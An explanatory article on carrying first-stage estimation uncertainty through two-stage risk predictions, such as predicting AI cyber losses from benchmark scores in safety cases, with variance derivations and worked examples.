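# Carrying uncertainty through two-stage predictions in AI safety cases

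## What is a two-stage prediction pipeline, and why do safety cases contain them?

In a two-stage prediction pipeline, one model estimates a quantity and a second model uses the estimate as an input. Economists and environmental health researchers have used these pipelines for decades. People who assess the risks of advanced AI systems now build them too, mostly because they have no alternative. They need to know how much harm a system would do after release, but before release there is no harm to measure. So they measure something else, usually how well the system does on a test, and predict the harm from that.

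Cybersecurity offers a fairly complete example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and ties each one to AI test results. An AI system attempts the 40 hacking puzzles of a benchmark called Cybench, or the 40 tasks of BountyBench, which use real software vulnerabilities. Its capability score is the hardest task it can complete. That score sets four values in a risk model: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying these values gives an expected loss in dollars per year.

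In the last step, a regulator or developer can compare the predicted loss with a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims for conclusions such as, with 90% confidence, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a system scores above some level.

The test in this chain is a capability evaluation, which estimates what an AI system can do. Its score is the first-stage estimate. The score is also an imputed value, meaning an estimate that stands in for something nobody observed, because the test shows only which puzzles the system solved. In a plug-in prediction, the analyst enters the imputed value into the risk model as if someone had observed it without error.

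To represent the best AI of October 2025 in their risk model, Murray, Quarks and their co-authors took Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench (elsewhere they give about 60%) and first converted it into the completion of one puzzle, "Labyrinth Linguist". To do this, they ranked the puzzles by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time on each. They call this measure noisy, and AI systems don't solve puzzles in exactly that order.

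In their risk model, an analyst can fix the capability level at one value or spread probability over several. The main results use a fixed level. That works for a conditional question, such as what the losses would be if attackers had an AI with that capability, but much less well for a forecast about a particular system, whose true level is uncertain. They call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also gives a conditional estimate. The experts it surveyed roughly tripled their median probability of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available. Whether that assumption holds is a first-stage question with its own uncertainty.

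### Where safety cases come in

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and interest in safety cases for advanced AI dates mostly from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which these hold. In the paper's sketch for an AI system, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year.

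No test can observe a rate that low, because testers would have to watch the system for about ten million years to expect a single event. Anyone arguing that a system meets such a limit therefore has to predict the rate from something observable, usually a capability evaluation.

The second stage can be hard to spot. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The whole "risk model" may be a threshold score below which systems are taken to be incapable of serious damage, but using it still means predicting harm from an estimate of capability. Feakins and his co-authors complain that AI safety cases rely on tests at the time of deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. If they are right, AI safety cases depend more heavily on first-stage estimates than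 traditional safety cases do.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) write that the top claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, even though the evidence seldom settles it. They also separate the probability inside a claim (the chance of harm) from the confidence that the claim is true. A plug-in prediction may give roughly the right chance of harm and still lead to too much confidence in the claim.

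### Three sources of error

Suppose, for simplicity, that the second model is a straight line,

$$y = a + b\,x + e,$$

where $x$ is a system's capability, $y$ is the loss it leads to (on some suitable scale), $a$ and $b$ are parameters that someone has fitted, and $e$ is whatever else affects the loss. Nobody has $x$ itself, so the prediction uses an estimate, $\hat{x}$.

The estimate $\hat{x}$ may be wrong. If the 40 Cybench puzzles were a random sample from a large pool of similar puzzles, a score of 55% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points from sampling alone. A different 40 puzzles could easily have given 47% or 63%.

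The parameters $a$ and $b$ may also be wrong. In the cyber models they come from judgment rather than fitting. Nine human experts estimated the risk factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and a language model simulating experts estimated them for the other scenarios. On the scenario that both groups covered, the human experts' estimates implied a larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

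Residual noise, the $e$ in the formula, would remain even if we knew everything else exactly. For example, ransom payments can vary widely from year to year, and criminal groups change their methods.

Statisticians call the uncertainty about $\hat{x}$, $a$ and $b$ parameter uncertainty, because more or better data would reduce it. A longer test narrows the range for $x$, and better records of past attacks narrow the range for $a$ and $b$, but neither reduces the uncertainty from $e$.

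### Intervals, coverage and draws

A confidence interval gives a range for a parameter, such as a system's true success rate on a class of puzzles, while a prediction interval gives a range for a new outcome, such as how many of the next ten puzzles the system will solve.

With 22 of 40 puzzles solved, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 70%. With 4,000 puzzles and the same 55% score, it would shrink to roughly 53% to 57%. But even if the rate were known to be exactly 55%, the number solved out of the next ten puzzles would fall between 3 and 8 about 95% of the time, and more testing wouldn't narrow that range. A prediction interval for those ten puzzles has to start from this range and then widen it, because the rate isn't known exactly.

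People confuse a confidence interval for the average loss with a range for actual losses, and published risk figures make this easy to do. The spreads that Murray and colleagues report around their cyber losses describe uncertainty about the *expected* annual loss, so they are closer to a confidence interval than to a range for next year's actual losses. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. They also held the capability level fixed, so the spreads reflect uncertainty about the risk factors and leave out the error in the capability estimate and the residual noise.

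Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value or, for a prediction interval, the actual outcome. A method under-covers if, for example, only 80 in 100 of its 95% intervals contain the true value. Coverage is a property of a method over many cases, so it cannot be determined from a single interval. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, warn that treating point estimates as known values often leads to bias and under-coverage in the next stage.

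Much of the later literature describes the first stage by a posterior distribution rather than by an estimate and an error bar. Before the test, an analyst assigns a probability to each possible success rate. The test results raise some of these probabilities and lower others, and the revised probabilities are the posterior distribution. If the analyst starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then after 22 successes in 40 tries, most of the probability lies between 40% and 70%, with a peak at 55%.

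Drawing from a posterior distribution means picking a value at random, with more plausible values picked more often. Five draws here might be 0.52, 0.61, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.58. A few thousand draws describe the distribution well enough for most purposes. For example, if 10% of the draws lie above a danger threshold, the probability that the true rate lies above it is about 10%. A list of draws is also easy to give to someone else.

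Larin and Kowal (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology*, give a formula for predictions that has all three sources of error in it. In slightly simplified notation,

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid \text{data}) = \int\!\!\int p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, \theta)\; p(\tilde{x} \mid \text{first-stage data})\; p(\theta \mid \text{all data})\; d\tilde{x}\, d\theta .$$

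Here $\tilde{y}$ is the new outcome, $\tilde{x}$ the unknown input for the new case, and $\theta$ the second model's parameters ($a$ and $b$ above). The factor $p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, \theta)$ represents the residual noise, $p(\tilde{x} \mid \text{first-stage data})$ the error in the first-stage estimate, and $p(\theta \mid \text{all data})$ the error in the fitted parameters. We can approximate the integral by drawing a capability $\tilde{x}$ and a set of parameters $\theta$, drawing an outcome $\tilde{y}$ given both, recording the outcome, and repeating thousands of times. The middle 95% of the outcomes is a prediction interval. A plug-in prediction uses the same steps but fixes the capability at $\hat{x}$ in every round, so it omits the error in the first-stage estimate.

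The factor for $\tilde{x}$ is what Larin and Kowal call a partial posterior, a posterior distribution of the first-stage quantity given only the first-stage data. It is the right distribution to use for a new case, but they argue that it isn't the right one to use when fitting $\theta$.

### Why anyone splits the work

A statistician might reasonably ask why the prediction is made in two stages. A single model that used the puzzle results and the losses together would at least avoid losing uncertainty between one stage and the next.

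Different people often build the two stages. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports that no existing cybersecurity benchmark maps its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a system could run a ransomware attack on its own. People who can write good benchmark tasks may not know how criminals operate. Data on attacks may also be hard to get, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Larin and Kowal describe the same obstacle in pollution research, where the people studying health get the output of a pollution model but may never see its input data or even its full specification.

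Some quantities are unobservable even in principle. Political scientists, for example, estimate legislators' preferences from voting records and then use those estimates to explain behaviour. An AI system's capability level is likewise a construct, which evaluators infer from its effects on test results.

The strongest reason for splitting a prediction into two stages is probably practical. A single score can serve many purposes, and redoing everything for each purpose takes a lot of work. In the ransomware scenario, each expert had to supply about 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. The process takes weeks or months. Once it is done, an analyst can look up the risk for a new AI system as soon as its score is available, or for a capability level that no system has reached yet. Lipman and Rodriguez mention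 the more modest advantages that a split pipeline often needs only a few calls to existing software and that one part can be replaced without changing the rest.

In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter suspects that experts would do better without the intermediate score, if someone told them everything the new system can do and asked for the median annual risk. That seems plausible for a single well-studied system, about which experts know far more than a benchmark score. But this approach gives up the reuse that a score allows, and the experts' answers still contain the same uncertainty about capability, in a form nobody else can inspect.

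### Generated regressors

Economists were the first to name this problem, and perhaps the first to encounter it. In a regression, the inputs that explain an outcome are called regressors. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, called regressors "generated" if they came from an earlier estimation, and worked out how much their estimation error adds to the variance of the second-stage results.

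Macroeconomics had many such cases. Some theories held that only *unexpected* changes in the money supply affect output. Nobody can look up what people expected, so economists fitted an equation to forecast these changes, then used the difference between the actual and forecast values as the "surprise" in a second equation. *Econometric Issues in Macroeconomic Models with Generated Regressors* (Oxley and McAleer, 1993) later surveyed models with such surprise terms.

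Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, treated the general case of imputing an unobserved regressor from an auxiliary model, which produces a "generated regressor". They showed that ignoring the sampling error in the imputed values biases the second-step hypothesis tests, even in large samples. They supplied a general correction and two published applications in which it made a major difference to the tests. Some researchers are still unaware of the problem. In *Generated Regressors, or Why Regressing on x̂ Can Be a Problem*, the economist Marc Bellemare recalls asking graduate students whether their regressions contained any generated regressors and getting puzzled looks. He warns that the problem leads to standard errors that are too small, and so to findings of significance where there is none.

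Environmental health researchers have the same difficulty with air pollution. Monitoring stations don't cover everywhere people live, so researchers use a model to estimate exposure in each county or neighbourhood. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes such estimates, which academics, government and industry use. Larin and Kowal report that most health studies then treat the modelled pollution as a known quantity when relating it to illness or death.

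Modelled pollution corresponds to the capability score, and deaths correspond to the cyber losses. An important difference is that an epidemiologist can fit the second stage to real death counts, county by county. Data on harm directly traceable to AI systems are still scarce, so the second stage of an AI risk model rests largely on expert judgment, and there are few outcomes to check it against.

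## Why does treating an estimate as an observation understate prediction error?

Suppose a test puts an AI system's capability one unit too low, and each unit of capability adds 5 units of loss. The predicted loss will be 5 units too low, even if the risk model is perfect and there is no random variation in that year's loss. A plug-in prediction treats the estimated capability as the true value, so its stated uncertainty leaves out this error.

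The size of the omission follows from the law of total variance. If an outcome $y$ depends on something uncertain, $w$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid w)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid w]).$$

The first term is the average spread in $y$ that remains once we know $w$. The second is the spread in our best prediction of $y$ as $w$ varies. For example, a commuter who hasn't seen the weather forecast faces both kinds of spread. Journey times vary among dry days and among wet days, which gives the first term, and wet days are slower on average, which gives the second. A commuter who assumes dry weather leaves out the second term.

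### Splitting the variance into four terms

Take the straight line again, $y = a + b\,x + e$, and write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the residual noise $e$. Fitting the line gives estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, and the first stage gives $\hat x$ with standard error $s$. The derivation needs some assumptions:

- The true $x$ varies around $\hat x$ with standard deviation $s$, and the error in $\hat x$ is independent of the errors in $\hat a$ and $\hat b$.
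- The noise $e$ averages zero, has the same variance at every level of capability, and is independent of the other errors.
- Whoever fitted the line used accurately measured inputs (if they used estimates, $\sigma^2$ may already contain some first-stage error, which is a matter for the next section).

Now apply the law with $x$, $a$ and $b$ together in the role of $w$. Once we know all three, only the noise is left, so

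$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a + b\,x).$$

Apply the law a second time, to $a + b\,x$, with $a$ and $b$ in the role of $w$. For fixed $a$ and $b$, the quantity $a + b\,x$ has mean $a + b\,\hat x$ and variance $b^2 s^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(a + b\,x) = s^2\,E[b^2] + \mathrm{Var}(a + b\,\hat x).$$

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so $E[b^2] = \hat b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$, and the whole variance comes to

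$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2 + \hat b^2 s^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a + b\,\hat x) + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

A plug-in prediction that reports only residual noise includes $\sigma^2$ and omits the other three terms. The term $\hat b^2 s^2$ is the first-stage error variance, scaled by the square of the estimated slope. $\mathrm{Var}(a + b\,\hat x)$ is the uncertainty about the height of the fitted line at the estimate. The last term, $s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$, arises because the two kinds of error multiply. If the slope is steeper than estimated, the same error in capability produces a larger error in predicted loss.

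In *Bayes Linear Analysis for Statistical Modelling with Uncertain Inputs*, Jackson and Woods (2023) derive a more general version that covers many inputs at once and the covariance between two predictions. They use only means, variances and covariances, so they don't have to choose a full probability distribution. The four terms above don't depend on a normal distribution either. We make that assumption only when we turn a variance into a probability.

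The formula assumes that $s$ describes how a system's true capability scatters around the estimate $\hat x$, but a test's standard error describes how scores scatter around the true capability. Larin and Kowal give a simple case where the two differ. True values have mean zero and variance $\sigma_\zeta^2$, and a measurement $z$ adds error with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Given the measurement, the true value has mean $\lambda z$ and variance $\lambda\sigma_u^2$, where $\lambda = \sigma_\zeta^2/(\sigma_\zeta^2 + \sigma_u^2)$. If $\sigma_\zeta^2 = \sigma_u^2$, a measurement of 2 implies a true value of about 1, because an unusually high measurement is probably partly luck. So $\hat x$ and $s$ should be the mean and standard deviation of the posterior distribution. When measurement error is small compared with the real differences between systems, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the distinction hardly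 matters.

### A worked example

Let the slope be 5, the standard error of the capability estimate 1, and the standard deviation of the residual noise 3. A safety limit lies 8 units above the central prediction. For now, suppose we know the line exactly.

The plug-in standard deviation is 3. The limit is 2.67 standard deviations above the prediction, so under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it is 0.4%.

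With first-stage error included, the variance is $9 + 5^2 \times 1^2 = 34$, so the standard deviation is 5.8. The limit is then 1.37 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is 8.5%, more than twenty times the plug-in figure.

The plug-in 95% interval extends 5.9 units either side of the central prediction. That is just over one true standard deviation of the prediction error, so the interval covers only about 69% of outcomes. It would have to extend 11.4 units each way to cover 95%.

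The line is also uncertain. Suppose its height at $\hat x$ has a variance of 4 and its slope has a variance of 1. The total variance is then $9 + 25 + 4 + 1 = 39$, so the standard deviation is 6.2 and the chance of exceeding the limit is 10%.

| What the prediction allows for | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual noise only | 9 | 3.0 | 0.4% |
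| Residual noise and the fitted line | 13 | 3.6 | 1.3% |
| Residual noise and first-stage error | 34 | 5.8 | 8.5% |
| All four terms | 39 | 6.2 | 10% |

First-stage error contributes 25 of the 39 units of variance. The first-stage standard error is only 1, compared with residual noise of 3, but it is multiplied by the slope of 5 and then squared to give its contribution to the variance.

The 10% is an approximation. *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic*, a 1996 paper on regression forecasts with uncertain inputs, points out that the forecast error isn't normal even when the errors in the inputs are. The prediction multiplies an uncertain slope by an uncertain input, and the product of two normal quantities is not normal. This makes little difference here. If the slope error is uncorrelated with the error in the line's height at $\hat x$,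 an exact calculation gives 9.8%.

The smallest term, the product of the two variances, can appear with either sign, which can confuse anyone who compares formulas from different papers. In *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments*, Hrachov, Piepho and colleagues (2025) predict rice yields in Bangladesh from weather and soil. Their theoretical variance adds the product, as above, but the version they compute from data subtracts it.

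The sign changes because the square of an estimated slope is, on average, larger than the square of the true slope. If the true slope is 5 and the estimates come out at 4 or 6 with equal probability, their squares are 16 and 36, which average 26 instead of 25. The same happens with the square of the estimated input. Correcting for both subtracts the product term twice, which changes its sign from plus to minus. In the example, the variance would be 37 instead of 39, and the chance of exceeding the limit would be 9.4%. The plus sign is right when $\hat b$ and $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ describe a posterior distribution, and the minus sign is right when $\hat b$ is an unbiased estimate of a fixed slope.

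### When the errors are not independent

Jackson and Woods assume that the residual noise is uncorrelated with the coefficients, which they call a reasonable extension of the usual assumption for known inputs. Hrachov and colleagues assume that the weather data and the yield data are independent once the weather is taken into account. These assumptions are harder to defend for AI systems than for rice yields.

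Suppose a test misses a new skill, so a system is more capable than its score suggests. Criminals may then use that skill in ways that the risk model didn't anticipate, so the residual is also higher than expected. The errors reinforce each other, and the variance gains another term, $2\,\hat b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, e)$. In the example with a known line, a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors adds 9 to the variance of 34, which raises the standard deviation from 5.8 to 6.6. A correlation of −0.3 subtracts 9 and lowers the standard deviation to 5.0, which is still well above the plug-in figure of 3.

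Errors in the capability estimate and the fitted line can also be correlated, for instance if the experts who supplied the risk model's parameters relied on the same flawed benchmark that later scores the new system. It's hard to guess whether this increases or decreases the prediction error without knowing the flaw. If the benchmark overrates every system by the same amount, the error in the line may cancel the error in the score.

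The residual variance can also be too large for the quantity being predicted. *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) divides a regression's error term into the model's own error and the error in measuring the outcome. If someone fits the loss model to victims' reports, which are sometimes wrong, $\sigma^2$ includes the variance of the reporting errors. That variance belongs in a prediction of next year's *reported* losses, but someone predicting actual losses should subtract it. Leaving it in could offset some of the missing first-stage error, but only by coincidence.

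### Why ordinary prediction intervals leave it out

Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, already gave formulae for the standard error of a forecast whose inputs are uncertain. Economists often need these formulae because a forecast of next year's consumption, for example, may depend on next year's income, which they must also forecast.

Almost thirty years later, Tashman, Bakken and Buzas (2000) wrote that the standard formula was well understood to give intervals that are too narrow, mainly because it leaves out the error in the inputs. They also complained that most business forecasting software still offered only that formula.

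The standard formula comes from least-squares regression, the usual method for fitting a line. *Reliable estimation of prediction uncertainty for physico-chemical property models* (2017) lists "variance-free input variables" among that method's critical assumptions. When the inputs are known, the forecast variance is the residual variance plus the variance of the fitted line, and an analyst can compute both from the second-stage data alone. Those data don't include $s$, so software can't account for it unless the analyst supplies it.

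*Forecast Basics*, part of the manual for the economics statistics package EViews, describes forecast standard errors with these two components. According to the manual, coefficient uncertainty increases as the inputs move away from their averages. That matters for a new AI system, which may well score higher than any system used to fit the risk model. In the worked example, this method would give a standard error of 3.6 and a 1.3% chance of exceeding the limit. An analyst could reasonably say that an interval based on this standard error allows for parameter uncertainty, but the interval would still be much too narrow.

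*Least Squares Prediction* (Lin, 2016), a set of econometrics notes, lists the forecast error of an input as a possible source of error, but the variance formula that follows has no term for it.

The usual ways of checking a model can also miss this problem. Allen (2017), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*, observes that econometricians typically forecast with the actual values of the explanatory variables, even when these might not have been available at the time. Hrachov and colleagues find the same practice in crop research. Researchers leave out one environment (a location in a particular year), fit the model to the others, and then predict the missing environment's yields from the weather that actually occurred there. This shows whether weather helps to predict yield. But a farmer choosing a variety for next season doesn't have next season's weather, and Hrachov and colleagues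 contend that the check doesn't represent a realistic prediction.

Their own method starts by identifying what the farmer wants to know. For a farm's long-term average yield, the relevant input is its long-term average weather. That average still has to be estimated, but year-to-year variation in weather adds nothing to the prediction variance. For next year's yield, the variance also includes the squared slope times the year-to-year variance of the weather. The two predictions can have the same central value but very different intervals.

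The same applies to the conditional estimates in the cyber models. They fix $x$, so they should not include $s$, but an interval that is correct for such an estimate is too narrow for forecasting the losses from a particular system.

### Why unlikely harms suffer most

The further the limit lies above the central prediction, the larger the factor by which the plug-in probability understates the chance of exceeding it. In the example, the standard deviation is 3 for the plug-in calculation and 5.8 for the corrected one. With a limit 3 units above the central prediction, the plug-in chance of exceeding it is 16% and the corrected chance is 30%, so the plug-in figure is too low by a factor of about two. At 8 units, it is too low by a factor of 22. At 12 units, the plug-in chance is 3 in 100,000 and the corrected chance is 2%, a factor of over 600.

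The factor grows so fast because the tail of a normal distribution falls off roughly as $\exp(-d^2/2V)$, where $d$ is the distance to the limit and $V$ the variance. With a plug-in variance $V_0$ and a full variance $V_1$, the ratio of the two probabilities grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{V_0} - \frac{1}{V_1}\right)\right].$$

Doubling the distance multiplies the exponent by four. Safety limits tend to be far from the central prediction, because a developer is unlikely to propose releasing a system that is expected to come close to one.

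Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case aims for a probability below one in ten million per year. In the example, a plug-in calculation puts the chance of exceeding a limit 15.6 units above the central prediction at one in ten million. Including first-stage error raises that chance to about one in 270. No plausible correction to the residual noise would change the result as much.

These ratios rely on normal distributions, which is a strong assumption far out in the tails. If the capability estimate occasionally misses by a very large amount, the plug-in probability may be even further off. But if the residual noise occasionally produces enormous losses, as a cyberattack that spreads out of control might, most extreme outcomes come from the noise. The plug-in prediction already includes those outcomes, so first-stage error changes the far tail much less. Anyone who quotes a ratio like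 600 should say which distribution it came from.

The plug-in probability of exceeding the limit can also be too high. This happens when the limit lies below the central prediction, because a wider distribution then puts more outcomes on the safe side of the limit. If the limit is 8 units below the central prediction, the plug-in probability is 99.6% and the corrected probability is 91.5%. In a symmetric example like this one, accounting for first-stage error always moves the probability towards 50%.

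### Curved models also shift the central prediction

If the second-stage model is linear, first-stage error widens the prediction interval without shifting its centre. Many risk models are nonlinear, and in those the error also makes the central prediction wrong.

A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so modellers often use a logistic curve, which converts log-odds $z$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

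Suppose a system's estimated log-odds of causing some serious harm are −4, with a standard error of 1.5. The plug-in risk, which treats this estimate as exact, is 1.8%.

If the true log-odds are one standard error below the estimate, at −5.5, the risk is 0.4%, which is 1.4 percentage points lower than the risk at the estimate. If they are one standard error above it, at −2.5, the risk is 7.6%, which is 5.8 points higher. The average of these two risks is 4.0%, and averaging over the whole normal distribution gives about 4.4%. About 60% of that average comes from log-odds above −2.5, which have a probability of only one in six.

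The 1.8% comes from the most plausible value for the log-odds, −4, and is the median risk, so the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. But suppose that evaluators assessed 1,000 systems and estimated the log-odds for each at −4, with a standard error of 1.5. If those standard errors were right, about 44 systems would go on to cause the harm, while the plug-in prediction would be 18. For a single yes-or-no event, a forecaster needs only the average risk. There is no interval to widen, so the only effect of the first-stage error is to raise the predicted risk from 1.8% to 4.4%.

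For any smooth risk curve $g$, a useful approximation is

$$E[g(x)] \approx g(\hat x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\hat x)\,s^2,$$

where $g''$ is the second derivative, which is positive where the curve bends upwards. Mathematicians know the general result as Jensen's inequality: averaging over an uncertain input raises the prediction if the curve bends upwards and lowers it if the curve bends downwards. Here the approximation gives 3.7%, which is too low because an error of 1.5 is large for this curve.

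Lin's notes cover regressions that predict the logarithm of an outcome. Converting the predicted logarithm back gives the median outcome. Because an exponential curve bends upwards everywhere, the mean is higher than the median by a factor of $e^{s^2/2}$, where $s$ is here the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm. The mean is 65% higher when $s = 1$ and about three times as high as the median when $s = 1.5$. Lin's $s$ comes from the residual noise and the coefficients, but the arithmetic is the same for an error in the input. Models that multiply several risk factors together, as the cyber loss models do, are likely to behave like this if a small gain in capability raises each factor by some percentage.

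Jackson and Woods's motivating example is such a chain, in which one simulator predicts how anthrax spreads through the air and another converts the dose into a response. They give the second simulator a mean and a variance for the dose instead of a single number. They note that an analyst who uses curved functions of an input also has to specify means and variances for the *transformed* input. In general, the mean and variance of the dose aren't enough to determine the average response.

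Averaging instead lowers the predicted risk where the risk curve flattens. The upper half of a logistic curve bends downwards, so at log-odds of +4, with the same standard error, the plug-in probability of 98.2% falls to 95.6% after averaging. A plug-in prediction therefore overstates the risk when the harm is more likely than not. It may also overstate losses that level off at high capability, for example because a system that can already carry out every step of an attack would do little more damage if it became more capable.

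Whether a lower figure is reassuring depends on which event the curve describes. If 98.2% is the estimated chance that a safeguard works, averaging lowers it to 95.6%, and the chance that it fails rises from 1.8% to 4.4%.

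## When is the understatement large, and when is it negligible?

The variance formula in the previous section assumed that the risk model was fitted to systems' true capabilities, which are usually unknown. If the model was fitted to test scores instead, errors in those scores add to the scatter around the fitted line, so the estimated residual variance already includes their effect. A plug-in prediction interval can then have about the right width, even though it doesn't account for first-stage error separately.

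### The data behind the second model

Larin and Kowal add a second stage to their measurement example from the previous section, with normal distributions throughout. In terms of capability and loss, each unit of capability adds 4 units of loss, and the residual noise has variance 2. True capability and the independent test error each have variance 1, so $\lambda = 0.5$. A system that scores $z$ therefore has a true capability with mean $z/2$ and variance 0.5.

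Suppose an analyst computes this posterior mean for many past systems and fits a line relating their losses to it. The slope comes out at 4, which is correct. The losses scatter around the line partly because of the residual noise and partly because each system's true capability differs from its posterior mean. The slope multiplies that difference, so the variance around the line is

$$2 + 4^2 \times 0.5 = 10.$$

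The regression can't separate the two sources, so its residual variance is 10. This overestimates the variance of the residual noise by a factor of five, but it is the right variance for predicting the loss from a new system that takes the same test. The plug-in 95% interval extends 6.2 units on either side of the prediction and covers 95% of outcomes.

Now suppose the analyst fitted the line to systems whose true capabilities were known, then entered the posterior mean for a new system. The model's variance is 2, but the new system's loss still varies around the prediction with a variance of 10. So the model's 95% interval extends only 2.8 units each way and covers about 62% of outcomes.

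Both predictions are plug-in predictions with the same slope and input. A reviewer can't know which interval to trust without finding out what data went into the second model.

A reviewer who doesn't ask may also widen an interval that was already right. Adding the first-stage term to the absorbed variance of 10 gives 18, and the resulting "95%" interval covers about 99% of outcomes. This mistake is safer than covering 62%, but it could lead a developer to hold back a system unnecessarily.

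Medical researchers know the favourable case well, because their models often use imprecise measurements such as a single blood pressure reading. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, note that such a model can still give valid predictions in the setting where it was developed, and elsewhere if the measurements there contain a similar amount of error.

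The cyber risk models described earlier look more like the unfavourable case, because the experts' estimates take the capability level as given.

### Attenuation

If the analyst uses the raw scores instead of the posterior means, the slope comes out at 2, half its true value. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Errors in the scores spread the systems out along the horizontal axis without changing their losses, so the same rise in losses extends over a wider range of scores and the line is flatter. In symbols, the fitted slope is

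$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{4 \times 1}{1 + 1} = 2,$$

which in general is $\lambda$ times the true slope.

Posterior means avoid this because they are already pulled towards the average. Halving every score halves the covariance with the losses but divides the variance of the scores by four, so the slope doubles, back to 4. But computing posterior means requires knowing $\lambda$, which depends on both the test's error and the real spread between systems. That spread may be hard to estimate from only a few systems.

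Attenuation does not make predictions of losses from scores worse. A slope of 2 applied to $z$ gives the same prediction as a slope of 4 applied to $z/2$, and the residual variance is 10 either way. Attenuation matters when someone reads the slope as the effect of capability itself. If a developer asks how much more damage a system would do if its true capability were one unit higher, the raw-score model gives 2, but the correct answer is 4. A shallow slope in a safety case may therefore mean only that the test was noisy.

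Mixing the two kinds of input is worse still. If someone takes the slope of 4 from accurately measured systems and applies it to a new system's raw score, the prediction errors have a variance of 18. An interval based on the reported variance of 2 then covers only about 49% of outcomes.

### A new system that the test measures badly

A residual variance of 10 is right only if the test measures the new system about as well as it measured the old ones. That is often doubtful for the systems people worry about most, because a test provides little information about a system that can easily do nearly all of it.

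On the benchmark of 40 puzzles, the standard error of a system's log-odds of success is about 0.32 if it solves 22 and about 1.0 if it solves 39, so the error variance is ten times as large in the second case. If a system solves all 40, the usual estimate of the log-odds is infinite, and the result gives only a lower limit on capability.

How much this harms the prediction depends on whether the new system resembles the old ones. If it comes from the same population, its true capability has a variance of only 1, even without a test. The loss then has a variance of $2 + 16 = 18$, and an interval based on the absorbed variance of 10 still covers about 86% of outcomes. But a system that outperforms all its predecessors isn't typical of that population. For example, if its capability has a posterior variance of 4, the loss has a variance of 66 and the interval covers about 55% of outcomes.

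Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, examined such mismatches in medical models. They compared models fitted to precise measurements and then given noisy ones, models fitted to noisy measurements and then given precise ones, and models with noisy measurements throughout. Mismatches could make the predicted risks wrong and make the model worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, sometimes so much that the model might no longer be clinically useful.

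In the later study, Luijken and colleagues simulated a million patients at a time. They fitted a survival model to one measurement, then applied it to a different measurement of the same quantity, with added noise, a constant shift or a change of scale. They scored the model's accuracy on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every patient the average risk. The index fell from 0.17 with matching measurements to −0.17 in the worst mismatch, so the model was less accurate than the average risk.

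They propose that before using a model, researchers find out how much worse the measurements will be in practice and simulate the effect on its predictions. In their example, a diabetes model is validated with body mass index calculated from measured height and weight, but a clinic might use it with heights and weights that patients report themselves. An AI evaluator could do something similar by removing the harder tasks from old test results until the test is as uninformative about the old systems as it is about the new one.

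Switching to a *more* precise test can also make the interval cover too few outcomes. Suppose the analyst fitted the line to raw scores, obtaining a slope of 2 and a variance of 10, and evaluators then introduced a nearly perfect test. For a new system that scores 3 on this test, the model predicts a loss of 6, with an interval from about −0.2 to 12.2. The true expected loss is 12, so the interval covers only about 56% of outcomes, and practically all the misses are losses above its upper end. If the capability test is improved after the risk model is fitted, the analyst should refit the model, or at least correct the slope.

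### Errors that systems share

The errors of different systems are often correlated, though we have treated them as independent so far. For example, if the puzzles in a benchmark are all easier than real attacks, every system looks more capable than it is.

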